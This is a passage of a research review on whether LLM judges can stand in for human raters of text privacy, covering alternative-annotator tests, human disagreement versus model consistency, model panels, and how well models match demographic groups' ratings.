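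Since even a perfect judge can't agree fully with individuals, researchers need another way to decide whether a model can stand in for a human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with each rater in turn. On a numerical scale, the test works as follows:

1. At least three people rate the same texts, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the model rates them too.
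2. The researchers leave out one person. For each text, they measure how far the model's rating is from the remaining people's ratings, and how far the left-out person's rating is from them.
3. They count the share of texts on which the model is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. A tie counts for both.
4. They subtract a small allowance from the person's share because the model is cheaper. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. The model wins against this person if its share is still higher by a statistically significant margin.
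5. They repeat the comparison for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

A judge can do well on this test while disagreeing with most individuals. For example, the chemotherapy message received ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. Suppose the judge gives it a 3 and the researchers leave out one of the people who chose 5. The judge's average squared difference from the remaining ratings (1, 1, 3 and 5) is 3 and the left-out person's is 9, so the judge wins. It also beats the other person who chose 5 and both people who chose 1, and it ties with the one who chose 3, although its rating differs by two points from those of four of the five people.

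This holds beyond the example. Calderon and colleagues prove that, under their test, the best possible judge always gives the average rating on a numerical scale and the majority's answer for categories.

The test covered ten data sets and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the ten data sets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The results varied a lot by task. For star ratings in restaurant reviews, GPT-4o won against nine of the ten raters. On a task where experts compared two chatbot conversations, no model passed with a plain prompt.

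The data set most similar to the privacy ratings asked people to rate the quality of prompts from 1 to 5. Raters' scores correlated with one another at only 0.41, and GPT-4o-mini outperformed 12 of the 13 raters even though its own correlation with the human ratings was just 0.46. When people disagree this much, a model can rate better than most of them and still predict any one person's ratings poorly.

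When most human ratings are the same, a judge can also pass just by giving that rating most of the time. People rating the factual consistency of summaries gave the top score 89% of the time. A small Mistral model passed because it also gave mostly top scores, while more capable models spread their ratings and failed. The same could happen with privacy ratings of tweets, since most tweets are harmless. A judge that gives every tweet a 1 would be hard to beat, but it would never flag the rare tweet that reveals something private.

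### A test for studies in which raters see different texts

The Alternative Annotator Test doesn't suit the 677-rater study because it requires people who have rated many of the same texts. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least 30 texts per person, and the privacy raters scored 20 each. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, propose a version that ignores who gave which rating:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of texts and, for each text, three of its human ratings.
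2. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings.
3. They replace one of the three ratings of each text with the model's and calculate alpha again.
4. They allow a small loss, by default a tenth of the human disagreement. With a human alpha of 0.39, that is 0.1 × (1 − 0.39), or about 0.06.
5. They repeat this with hundreds of new samples. The model passes if alpha stays within the allowance in at least about 95% of them.

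Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason before answering, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set. With the best prompt for each model, they passed in 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 data sets. The task mattered a great deal, since every text model passed on the restaurant reviews and none passed on the persuasiveness of arguments.

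One image data set has known correct answers, so it can be used to check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

None of the 20 data sets contains privacy ratings, but the 250 privacy texts would meet the test's requirements. About 100 texts are often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2 among the human raters, because below 0.1 even a model that answers at random sometimes passes. On moral judgments of everyday anecdotes, replacing one human rating with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha from 0.38 to 0.45.

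The same arithmetic as before suggests that a perfect judge of the average would raise the privacy alpha from 0.39 to about 0.49. Mistral Large 3's pairwise figure gives a rough estimate of 0.46, so the model would probably pass.

### What passing means

A judge that passes either test is a good typical rater. It follows what the raters have in common at least about as well as another person from the same pool would. This can justify using the judge where a project needs a single rating per text, but it doesn't mean the judge represents everyone in the pool.

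Omar and colleagues show the difference by simulating a larger and a smaller group of raters, each with its own correct answers. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, even if it ignored the smaller one. When the larger group dominated the pool, a judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it made fewer errors than the raters did.

They also ran the test separately within 13 demographic groups, using ratings of whether a chatbot's replies were safe. Four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only one, Gemma 3 12B, passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and one of them also failed in two other groups. These failures are weaker evidence of bias than they might seem, because they were all narrow and a model that has to pass 13 tests has more chances to fail one by accident.

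A stricter version of the test also fails a judge that raises agreement too much, because such a judge hides differences between people. In the simulations, the ordinary test accepted 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the human raters, while the stricter test with the same allowance accepted 3%. A perfect judge of the average privacy rating would be a good replacement for one rater, but it would probably fail the stricter test because it would raise alpha from 0.39 to 0.49, which exceeds the allowance of 0.06.

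## The range of opinion on a single case

A judge may match the average rating but fail to predict what share of people would choose each point on the scale. In the most direct comparison on privacy, people often gave opposite answers about the same case, while language models gave nearly the same answer every time.

### Disagreement and run-to-run variation

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), Ni, Fan and colleagues score predictions of yes-or-no answers in two ways. Variance correlation measures whether a model predicts more disagreement on texts where people disagree more. Distributional alignment is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of people who answer yes. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. If 20% of people call a text private and the model predicts 80%, it gets the amount of disagreement exactly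 right but the majority wrong.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different rating when a researcher asks it again. The spread between runs measures how much chance affects the model's answer. It need not reflect how much people disagree, so five runs of a model are not a substitute for five raters. For example, a model could give the chemotherapy message a 3 in every run, even though the five people's ratings range from 1 to 5.

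Variation between runs also depends on how random the model's output is set to be. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response at a moderately random setting, and at least one rating in five differed from the model's most frequent score. A more random setting would add variation whether or not people disagree about the text.

Human ratings also vary for reasons other than opinion. Some raters are careless, and Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that forcing people to give a single answer can create disagreement. Two people who both find 3 and 4 reasonable will seem to disagree if one picks 3 and the other picks 4. Asking raters for every answer they find reasonable would reveal this. The distinction can affect which model is chosen as a judge.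 When the researchers chose among five commercial models for rating toxic comments, the usual check against a single "correct" label picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their own method picked.

### People and models on the same 90 scenarios

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, compared people and models on cases where an AI assistant handles private information. They took 90 random scenarios from PrivacyLens, a collection of everyday tasks such as answering an email or summarising a meeting. GPT-5, instructed to be discreet, wrote one response to each. Then 94 people in the United States rated five scenarios each, so every scenario had at least five raters.

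The participants answered three questions about helpfulness and four about privacy. The privacy questions asked how sensitive the information was, whether they would share it with an LLM, whether the response respected privacy norms, and whether it respected their own preferences. Five models answered the same questions, five times per scenario.

Participants' ratings showed little agreement (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36). The table gives the figures for the models, including the correlation between their average ratings and people's.

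| Judge | Alpha between runs | Correlation with people, privacy | Correlation with people, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3 (30 billion parameters) | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| All five models, 25 runs | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

In 78% of evaluations, people judged that the response mostly or completely complied with privacy norms. But in 30% of scenarios, at least two people chose opposite ends of the scale on this question. The share was 20% when they were asked whether they would use the response and 11% when they were asked whether it respected their own preferences. Each scenario had only five or so raters, and these shares would probably be higher with more, since a larger group is more likely to include someone at each end.

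People gave opposite answers more often about norms than about their own preferences, which is surprising because norms are supposed to be shared. But they didn't necessarily disagree more about norms, because the two questions had differently worded answer options, and complete agreement was rarer on preferences (5% of scenarios) than on norms (12%).

The models' answers hardly varied. Four of the five models never chose opposite ends of the norms scale for the same scenario, and GPT-5 did so in 1% of scenarios. When rating helpfulness, Qwen 3 gave five identical answers in 99% of scenarios and GPT-5 in 72%, while the participants all gave the same answer in 6%.

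In one scenario, the assistant's email contained a temporary password in plain text. Two people found this acceptable, and the others objected that nobody should send login details by email. In another, the assistant asked a childcare support network for advice and included the children's names. Three people thought this violated privacy norms, while two thought the names were relevant to the request. To match the distribution of opinions, a judge has to predict a split in both cases.

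In a scenario with credit card details, all five participants called the details sensitive, but Mistral's explanation was that the scenario contained no explicitly sensitive information such as financial data. That explanation is wrong, and more varied answers would not help when people are unanimous. Consistent answers could also be wrong. When someone asked for job-hunting tips and the assistant replied with news of a friend's interview, four of five people noticed that it hadn't answered the question, but all 25 model runs rated the reply as helpful.

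Pooling the 25 runs widened the range of answers but did not make it more informative. On the question about personal preferences, Qwen 3 always chose "agree", and the other models' answers ranged from "strongly disagree" to "agree". The pooled range was the same for every scenario, so it did not show which scenarios people disagreed about.

### Why the match with the average was weaker

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models follow even the average rating only weakly to moderately, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.68, a range that omits Mistral's 0.07 on privacy. GPT-5 did best, although it was rating its own responses, and pooling all the models did no better. But Meisenbacher and colleagues found very strong agreement with the average on the 250 isolated texts.

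One possible reason is that five people give a much noisier average than 55. The reliability formula gives the average of five raters with an alpha of 0.36 a reliability of about 0.74, so even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only about 0.86 (√0.74). GPT-5's correlation of 0.68 on privacy is about 79% of that limit, and would rise to about 0.78 with 55 raters per scenario. Noise therefore explains less than half of the gap between 0.68 and a perfect correlation, and very little of the low figures for Llama and Mistral.

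The limit may be lower for helpfulness, because the alpha of 0.36 covers all the questions together. People rated 87% of the responses helpful, so there are few differences between scenarios for a judge to predict. If the helpfulness ratings alone had an alpha of 0.10, the limit would be about 0.60, and GPT-5's 0.34 would look less poor.

The two studies also use different statistics. Loiseau and colleagues report an alpha of 0.716 for Mistral Large 3 on the isolated texts. Unlike a correlation, alpha is lower when a judge is too strict or too lenient overall. The model's correlation with the average must be at least about as high as its alpha and could be much higher. GPT-5's adjusted 0.78 is therefore not clearly worse, and the studies may differ less on the best judges than their conclusions suggest.

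The correlations in the scenario study also seem to combine answers to several questions. Wu and colleagues report the correlation of 0.24 for helpfulness as significant at p < 0.001, but a correlation of that size over only 90 scenarios would not reach that level. A combined correlation depends partly on how models and people rank the scenarios, and partly on whether both give higher answers to some questions than to others.

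Two of the models provide better evidence that the task matters. Llama 3.3 did nearly as well as the closed models on isolated texts but reached only 0.27 here. Mistral 7B had an alpha of 0.563 with the average on isolated texts but a correlation of 0.07 here. The exact model versions may differ, but noise in the human average can't explain drops this large.

The richer context is a plausible cause, because a scenario can include a long exchange of messages in which one detail decides the answer. The mistakes about the credit card and the job-hunting tips came from missing such a detail. The questions are also harder for a model to answer. The prompt told each model to imagine being the person in the scenario, but it is unclear whose preferences the model should use when asked about its own. Correlations for the sensitivity question alone, which is closest to the question about isolated texts,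 would help separate these explanations.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), a study outside privacy, shows that the type of question alone can make a large difference to how well models match individuals. Five models and three people per item rated the same answers in eight Indian languages. The models agreed with individuals 88% as well as people agreed with one another on whether an answer met checkable requirements, 58% as well on whether its language was acceptable, and 66% as well on whether it contained invented material. Questions about privacy norms and preferences have no checkable answer, so the type of question probably explains part of the weaker match on privacy.

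### Asking for the distribution

In the scenario study, each model gave one answer at a time. A researcher can instead ask a model what share of people would choose each answer. In 120 matched tests on hate speech, emotions and the quality of chatbot replies, Ni and colleagues compared this method with tallying ten separate answers from the model. Asking for the shares gave a better correlation between predicted and actual variance in people's answers in 95% of the tests. On the texts that divided people most, it came closer to the real shares in 98% of the tests. Tallying separate answers was better only for predicting the majority's answer.

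The low variation that Wu and colleagues found therefore shows that the models' repeated answers don't reproduce human disagreement, though the models might have predicted it if asked.

Asking a model directly for the range of opinion doesn't always work. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) reports that models asked for probabilities on offensive language often assigned all the probability to one answer, even when at least two of five people had disagreed with the rest. Training models to reason can make this worse. Ni and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with versions trained to reason through rewards for correct answers to problems such as mathematics. On the most divisive texts, the reasoning models came closer than the chat models to the actual split in human answers in only 18% of comparisons. The researchers read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model gave different predictions, and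 found that the reasoning model's predictions usually rested on the assumption that everyone would apply the instructions the same way. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step helped, so the problem may come more from the training than from the reasoning.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when models estimated what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic. With reasoning switched on, some models began applying a definition of toxicity instead of estimating people's answers. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

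Ni and colleagues trained small models on thousands of texts, each with several human ratings, and these models beat the best large models on most of the data sets. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) also uses human ratings, in this case to correct a judge's internal activations without retraining it, and reports gains for several families of models.

These 250 texts are too few to train a privacy judge this way on their own, but they would be a good test of one. With 55 raters, an observed share of 40% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With the scenarios' five raters, the standard error is about 22 points, which is too large to tell whether 40% or 60% of people would accept the password in the email.

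### Panels of models

Another approach treats different models as different raters. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, calculated how many randomly chosen people would predict the human distribution as accurately as a panel of 32 models. They measured error by adding up the squared gaps between the predicted and actual shares.

For the chemotherapy message, the actual shares are 40% at 1, 20% at 3 and 40% at 5. One randomly chosen person's rating has an expected error of 1 − (0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.64, and the average error for a group of m people is 0.64 ÷ m. If all 32 models answer 3, their error is 0.4² + 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.96. The panel's equivalent group size is 0.64 ÷ 0.96, or about two-thirds of a person.

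The real panels did only slightly better than this. On three tasks about what follows from a sentence or best explains a situation, a panel of 32 models was worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7, because averaging doesn't remove errors that the models share. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly estimate that, on their two subjective questions, no panel of their judges, however large, would come as close to the other raters' average as a single person does.

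Disagreement between models can still show where people are likely to disagree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three people classify texts from 14 political science studies. In the studies where people agreed best overall, two randomly drawn model answers differed 7.5% of the time on texts where the three people agreed, and 25% of the time on texts where they split. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses this kind of signal to decide which labels experts should review. A panel of models may therefore be good enough to pick out cases for people to look at, even if it can't predict how many people would take each side. But the signal can also fail, as it did in the privacy scenarios, where the range of answers about personal preferences didn't change.

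### Is consistency a virtue?

There is a good argument for wanting a judge to be consistent when it is used to estimate the average rating, just as a thermometer should give a steady reading in a room of constant temperature. Amin and colleagues split the expected squared error of an estimate into its squared bias and its variance. A randomly chosen person's rating is an unbiased estimate of the average but has high variance, while a model's rating may be biased but has very little variance.

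Individual privacy ratings of isolated texts have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. A model that is always half a point off is about as accurate as the average of eight people, because 1.4 ÷ √8 is about 0.5, and one that is always a full point off is about as accurate as the average of only two. In a test by Amin and colleagues, one model's estimate of how many women would find a comment toxic was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. A human average keeps improving as more people are added, but running the same model again barely helps.

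A model's consistency does not show how large its bias is. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two models rated 300 chatbot responses three times each. Their ratings were highly repeatable but correlated with human ratings at only 0.28 and 0.34. In the privacy scenarios, Llama 3.3 likewise had an alpha of 0.98 between runs but a correlation of 0.27 with people's ratings.

Some human disagreement is also worth removing. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one set of unclear instructions, agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer models also agreed more with those people. The five-point privacy scale mixes identifiability with intimacy, and could probably be improved in a similar way. Splitting it into two scales would reduce disagreement about what the question means, but people could still disagree about whether a password belongs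 in an email. Clearer rules can only help so much, because a rule that counted names would give perfectly consistent scores but rate the message about the sister's chemotherapy as harmless.

Wu and colleagues propose separating tasks with objective answers, where consistency is desirable, from tasks that depend on preferences, where a judge should show the range of opinion. This division is hard to apply to whole tasks, because one survey asked the same questions about the credit card and the password, and people were unanimous about the card but split over the password. A judge could also show the range without varying its answers. It could report every time that nearly everyone considers the card details sensitive and that people are divided about the password, with an estimate of the share on each side.

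## Demographic groups inside and outside the average

A judge can predict how many people take each side of a privacy question without predicting who they are. If most of the people who find the chemotherapy message extremely private are older, or come from one part of the world, a judge can match the average rating and still be wrong about that group.

### How an average can hide a group

Differences between groups can cancel out in an average. Suppose equal numbers of women and men rate the chemotherapy message, and women give it an average of 4 and men an average of 2. The overall average is 3, so a judge that answers 3 is one point too low for women and one point too high for men. Differences can also cancel out across texts. If women rate texts about health one point higher than men do and texts about money one point lower, the two groups will have the same average over a collection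 with equal numbers of each, even though they disagree about every text.

Two groups can also give a text the same average rating and still hold different opinions. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of an angry Reddit comment about laws on what women may do with their bodies, which four men and four women rated for offensiveness from 1 to 5. The men chose 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women chose 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, or 0.375 on the paper's 0-to-1 scale. But the men all stayed near the middle, while two of the women found the comment harmless and one found it very offensive. With only four people in each group, this difference could easily be chance, but comparing averages would miss it however large the groups were.

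A small group also has little effect on the average. Eight of the 677 people who rated privacy described themselves as non-binary. If they rated every text half a point higher than everyone else, they would raise the overall average by 8 × 0.5 ÷ 677, or 0.006 points. A judge's agreement with the average would hardly change even if its ratings did not reflect their views at all.

### The groups among the 677 raters

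Meisenbacher and colleagues asked participants for their country, age, gender and education. The table shows each group's mean rating and the agreement among its members (Krippendorff's alpha). The last column, calculated from the published means, shows how far the average of the nine larger models was from the group's average on a typical collection of texts.

| Group | People | Mean rating | Alpha within the group | Typical gap from the larger models |
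|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 236 | 2.4 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Asia | 35 | 2.4 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Europe | 287 | 2.4 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| North America | 69 | 2.4 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Oceania | 24 | 2.2 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| South America | 26 | 2.2 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Women | 302 | 2.4 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Men | 366 | 2.4 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Non-binary people | 8 | 2.9 | not reported | 0.54 |
| High school | 96 | 2.3 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
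| Associate's degree | 24 | 2.3 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Bachelor's degree | 324 | 2.4 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Master's degree | 182 | 2.4 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 51 | 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The overall means are similar across groups. Continent means range from 2.2 to 2.4, men and women both average 2.4, and the five age groups average 2.3 or 2.4. The non-binary raters are the exception, averaging 2.9, and they gave higher ratings than the full sample in all ten collections. But the same eight people rated each collection, so a few strict raters among them would raise the group's mean every time. If people's general strictness varies by about half a point, the mean of eight people would vary by about 0.2 points by chance. The difference may be real, but the sample is too small to establish it.

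Agreement within each continent varies more, from 0.31 in Africa to 0.49 in North America. Meisenbacher and colleagues warn that the figures for the smaller continents may be unreliable, but Africa and Europe each have more than 200 raters and still differ by 0.14. The researchers also report that agreement generally falls as education rises, but almost all of that fall comes from the 51 people with doctorates, who contributed only about four ratings per text.

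People agree about as much within their own demographic group as across the whole sample. The alpha for everyone together is 0.39. The average alpha within a continent, weighted by the number of people, is 0.40. Grouping people by gender gives 0.40, and grouping them by education gives 0.39. Demographic differences therefore don't explain most of the measured disagreement, which is between people in the same group.

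Low agreement within a group also limits how well any judge can match its members. Even a judge that exactly predicted each continent's average rating for every text would correlate with individual North American raters at about 0.70 but with individual African raters at only 0.56, so a lower correlation with African raters wouldn't by itself be evidence of bias.

Meisenbacher and colleagues did not calculate the models' agreement with each group's average, so they did not directly test whether models fail particular demographics. The last column of the table is a rough substitute. The larger models' average is about half as far from the North American means as from those of any other continent. In the published figures, North America is the closest continent to each of the nine models, though sometimes only narrowly. The models are about equally close to men and women, and no closer to graduates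 than to people who stopped at high school.

North Americans rated the posts from the mental-health forum 3.5 on average and Africans rated them 3.0, a gap that is probably too large to be chance. The GPT models' averages of 3.4 or 3.5 are too high to match the sample as a whole, but they fit the North American average. This is weak evidence that the models' ratings lean toward those of North Americans, because the sample includes only 69 of them and the nine models are too similar to count as nine separate results. The pattern would be worth checking text by text with the ratings that the researchers have released.

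The groups' similar means could hide larger differences on individual texts, because each mean combines either the 25 texts in a collection or all 250. Among the medical questions, for example, one group might rate texts about pregnancy higher and texts about infections lower than another group does, and the two could still have similar means. The means can also hide differences within a group, such as those between African countries or between younger and older women. Even the full data could reveal only large differences on a single text. Each text has about 23 European and 19 African ratings, so a gap of less than about 0.7 points could be chance. Oceania has only about two ratings per text.

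Meisenbacher and colleagues call the average of all ratings the "global" human opinion, but many people had no chance to contribute to it. Participants had to meet requirements for age, English and schooling, and to have completed at least 50 earlier studies on the recruitment website with an approval rate of at least 95%. About 82% had a bachelor's degree or higher. Only 8% were over 55, and only 5% came from Asia, where more than half of the world's people live. The average therefore reflects the views of educated, English-speaking internet users, mostly from Europe and Africa. The researchers recommend further work on how perceptions of privacy differ between cultures.

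### How opinions about privacy differ between countries, ages and genders

Larger surveys have compared countries directly, but they asked about the collection of personal data, not the sensitivity of a text. *Cross-Cultural Privacy Prediction* (Li, Kobsa and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 9,625 people in Australia, Canada, China, Germany, India, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person read six short scenarios from a set of 192 and decided whether each was acceptable. In one scenario, a company with no locations in the person's country collects their location and contact list from their phone, uses the data as agreed, and saves them time or money in return.

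The researchers then estimated how much each detail mattered in countries with different individualism scores. These published scores measure how far people are expected to look after only themselves and their immediate families. The researchers reported the effects as changes in the odds of acceptance, which are the number of people who accept for each person who refuses.

| Change in the scenario | Odds of acceptance in the US | Odds of acceptance in China |
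|---|---|---|
| Data used to make decisions automatically, not just as agreed | 89% lower | 51% lower |
| Collection benefits the community, compared with no other benefit | 24% higher | 128% higher |
| The government collects the data, not a company offering a free service | 2% lower | 24% higher |

A judge trained on American opinion could therefore misjudge Chinese opinion by giving too much weight to the purpose and too little to the public benefit. Making the judge stricter or more lenient overall would not fix this. These figures come from a statistical model that places each country on a line according to its individualism score, so they describe the general trend more than the answers of people in the US or China.

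The same survey shows how much people differ within a country. Demographics, attitudes and the details of the scenario predicted 76.2% of people's decisions correctly, and adding scores for national culture raised this to 76.8%. Culture can change which details matter to a population without helping much to predict what one person will accept.

Individualism is also an uncertain explanation. Gerdon (2024), in *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, ran a similar experiment in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. Respondents rated uses of data that varied in the type of data, who received it and whether people had to consent. The countries clearly differed in how acceptable people found each recipient, but people in more individualist countries did not consistently want more control. Respondents accepted the use of health data more than any other type, although many people consider health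 very private. The scenarios concerned uses with a public benefit, and Gerdon had expected the pandemic to make people more willing to share health data for such uses. Someone who gives the chemotherapy message a 5 might still want a hospital to use the sister's records for research.

Other surveys find national differences that are hard to combine into a single ranking. In *Global variations in online privacy concerns across 57 countries*, Engström, Eriksson and colleagues (2023) link concern about privacy to local norms about how much people disclose online, and note that researchers have not settled what causes the variation. In *The role of personal data value, culture and self-construal in online privacy*, Indian participants gave higher ratings than British and American participants on all five measures of how they perceive their personal data. But the British sample was representative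 of the population, while the Indian and American participants came from a website for paid online tasks. In *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), which surveyed people in seven countries about chatbots for mental wellbeing, British and American participants had the most positive views of the chatbots' privacy, and Dutch participants usually had the most negative. None of these surveys asked people to rate texts, so they can't show how much a judge's ratings should differ between countries.

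The evidence on gender and age suggests smaller differences. In *Types of Privacy Expectations*, a survey of 1,038 people about how websites handle data, men and women did not differ significantly on any of four kinds of expectation. Age differences were significant for all four, but the correlations with age were weak. Li, Kobsa and colleagues review some earlier studies that found women, particularly older women, more concerned than men. The nearly identical means for men and women among the 677 raters fit the newer survey better, though averages over many texts can hide opposite reactions.

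### Whose ratings a model gives by default

Researchers have tested more directly whether models favour particular groups, but on judgments other than privacy. Occhipinti and colleagues used people's ratings of how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, how polite 3,718 work emails were and how intimate 1,992 tweets were. The three sets contain 43,402 ratings from 971 people, or about six ratings per text. Intimacy is the closest of the three to privacy, and the privacy scale also covers it.

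They tested 23 open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, which have only learned to continue text. The other twelve were instruction-tuned, meaning that further training had taught them to follow requests, as chatbots do. Instead of asking for one rating, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the five answers. They compared these probabilities with the ratings from each demographic group as follows:

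score = 1 − (distance between the two distributions ÷ 4)

The distance is again the Wasserstein distance. On a five-point scale it can't exceed 4, so the score runs from 0 to 1. For the Reddit comment about women's bodies, the distance between the men's and women's ratings is 1. A judge that reproduced the men's ratings perfectly would score 1 for men and 0.75 for women, even though both groups have the same average.

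With no demographic information in the prompt, the models matched White raters best. The gap between their scores for White and Black raters averaged 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability one point further along the scale. Averaged over the three tasks, the models also matched people with college degrees best. Their scores for men and women differed by less than 0.01.

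Part of the racial gap comes from the uneven number of ratings per group. Many texts had only one Black or one Asian rater, and a single rating is harder to match than the fairly broad distribution of a group with five ratings. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, the gaps shrank, and a few reversed for base models, but all the instruction-tuned models still matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. The researchers therefore trust the order of the groups more than the size of the gaps.

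The closer match with college graduates is less consistent. All twelve instruction-tuned models matched them best on politeness, but on offensiveness nine came closest to people with a high-school education or less. The models split evenly on intimacy. The racial difference is more relevant to privacy, because all twelve models matched White raters better than Black raters on intimacy.

An earlier study, *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), found racial differences in how well GPT-4o and Claude matched people's ratings of offensiveness. It also found that the gap between the models' ratings and a person's grew by 0.01 points with each year of the person's age, or about 0.4 points over forty years. Age made no difference for politeness ratings.

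By contrast, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, found that how much people disagreed about a text predicted a model's agreement with a rater far better than any demographic characteristic did. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label four sets of texts for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, using three prompts for each set, and tested whether a rater's gender, race or education predicted whether the model would give the same answer. The models agreed more with white raters about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white raters in one of the two toxicity sets. They agreed less with men in that set and more with men in the other toxicity set. The estimated probabilities of agreement were all between 0.46 and 0.55.

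The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions. Both studies used offensiveness and politeness ratings from the same source, and both found that models agreed better with white raters on those ratings. The toxicity results are good evidence that this pattern doesn't extend to every task or every pool of raters. Within a set of ratings, all three models usually leaned toward the same group, so Brown and colleagues attribute the differences between sets to the texts and raters rather than the models.

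But their method could also have missed some differences. It counts only exact matches, not how close two ratings are, and it combines all non-white raters into one group. In the politeness ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues used, Black raters were about 0.11 points above the overall mean on the five-point scale and Asian raters about 0.11 points below it, so combining them hides both differences. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is "not a substantial concern", which is a strong claim to base on three models and four sets of English texts. Their results do give reason to doubt that models favour the same group everywhere.

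### Asking a judge to answer as a member of a group

Demographic prompting means telling a model to answer as a person of a stated age, gender, race or education, which might correct a default preference for one group. Occhipinti and colleagues put a short profile before the question, such as "you are White" or "you are 35 to 39 years old", and compared the model's answers with that group's ratings.

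The profiles improved ten of the eleven base models. Of the twelve instruction-tuned models, only five improved, two barely changed and five got worse. The average effect on the instruction-tuned models was close to zero because gains for some groups cancelled losses for others. Scores rose slightly for White raters and for men, but fell for women and Asian raters. They fell most for Black raters, by 0.033, so these models predicted Black people's ratings better when the prompt did not mention race.

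The losses were largest for offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.087 for Black women. On intimacy, only Black raters had a clear loss, and it was much smaller (0.018). On politeness, no minority group had a loss. Larger models started closer to people's ratings but didn't respond any better to the profiles.

To find out why, the researchers compared how far each group's actual ratings differ from the overall mean with how far the profile shifted the model's ratings. The table gives some of these results for the instruction-tuned models, converted to points on the five-point scale.

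| Task and group | Real difference from the overall mean | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Politeness, Black raters | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Politeness, Asian raters | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Intimacy, Black raters | +0.19 | +0.12 |
| Intimacy, Asian raters | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Intimacy, women | +0.04 | +0.04 |

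Black raters found the comments more offensive than others did, but the profile exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings hardly differed from the overall mean, yet the profile raised the model's ratings. For Asian raters, the model's politeness ratings moved in the wrong direction. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profile activates a stereotype of the group, particularly the expectation that its members take offence more easily. The results for intimacy fit this explanation less well, since the change for women was about right and the change for Black raters was in the right direction but too small.

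Another likely cause of the loss on intimacy for Black raters is that the model's ratings were already too high. Suppose people in general give a tweet 2.0 for intimacy, Black raters give it 2.2, and the model gives it 2.6. If the profile raises the model's rating to 2.7, the change is in the right direction but takes the model further from Black raters. The researchers found this pattern across groups. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the more the model's score fell, with a correlation of −0.93. On politeness, where the models' ratings started out too low, raising them usually helped, even for groups that actually rated politeness lower than average. A lower score therefore doesn't prove a stereotype, and the comparison in the table is better evidence of one.

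Telling a model to answer as a member of a group can also produce the group's typical answer and lose the disagreement within it. Two of the four women who rated the Reddit comment about women's bodies chose the lowest rating, but one chose the highest. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 70B to answer as a woman, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and practically none on "very offensive".

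The wording of the profile also matters. A second version of the prompt was a short interview in which the model stated its own race, age or gender. With this wording, the instruction-tuned models got worse for all sixteen groups, including White raters and men. The losses for Black raters therefore seem more dependable than the gains for White raters.

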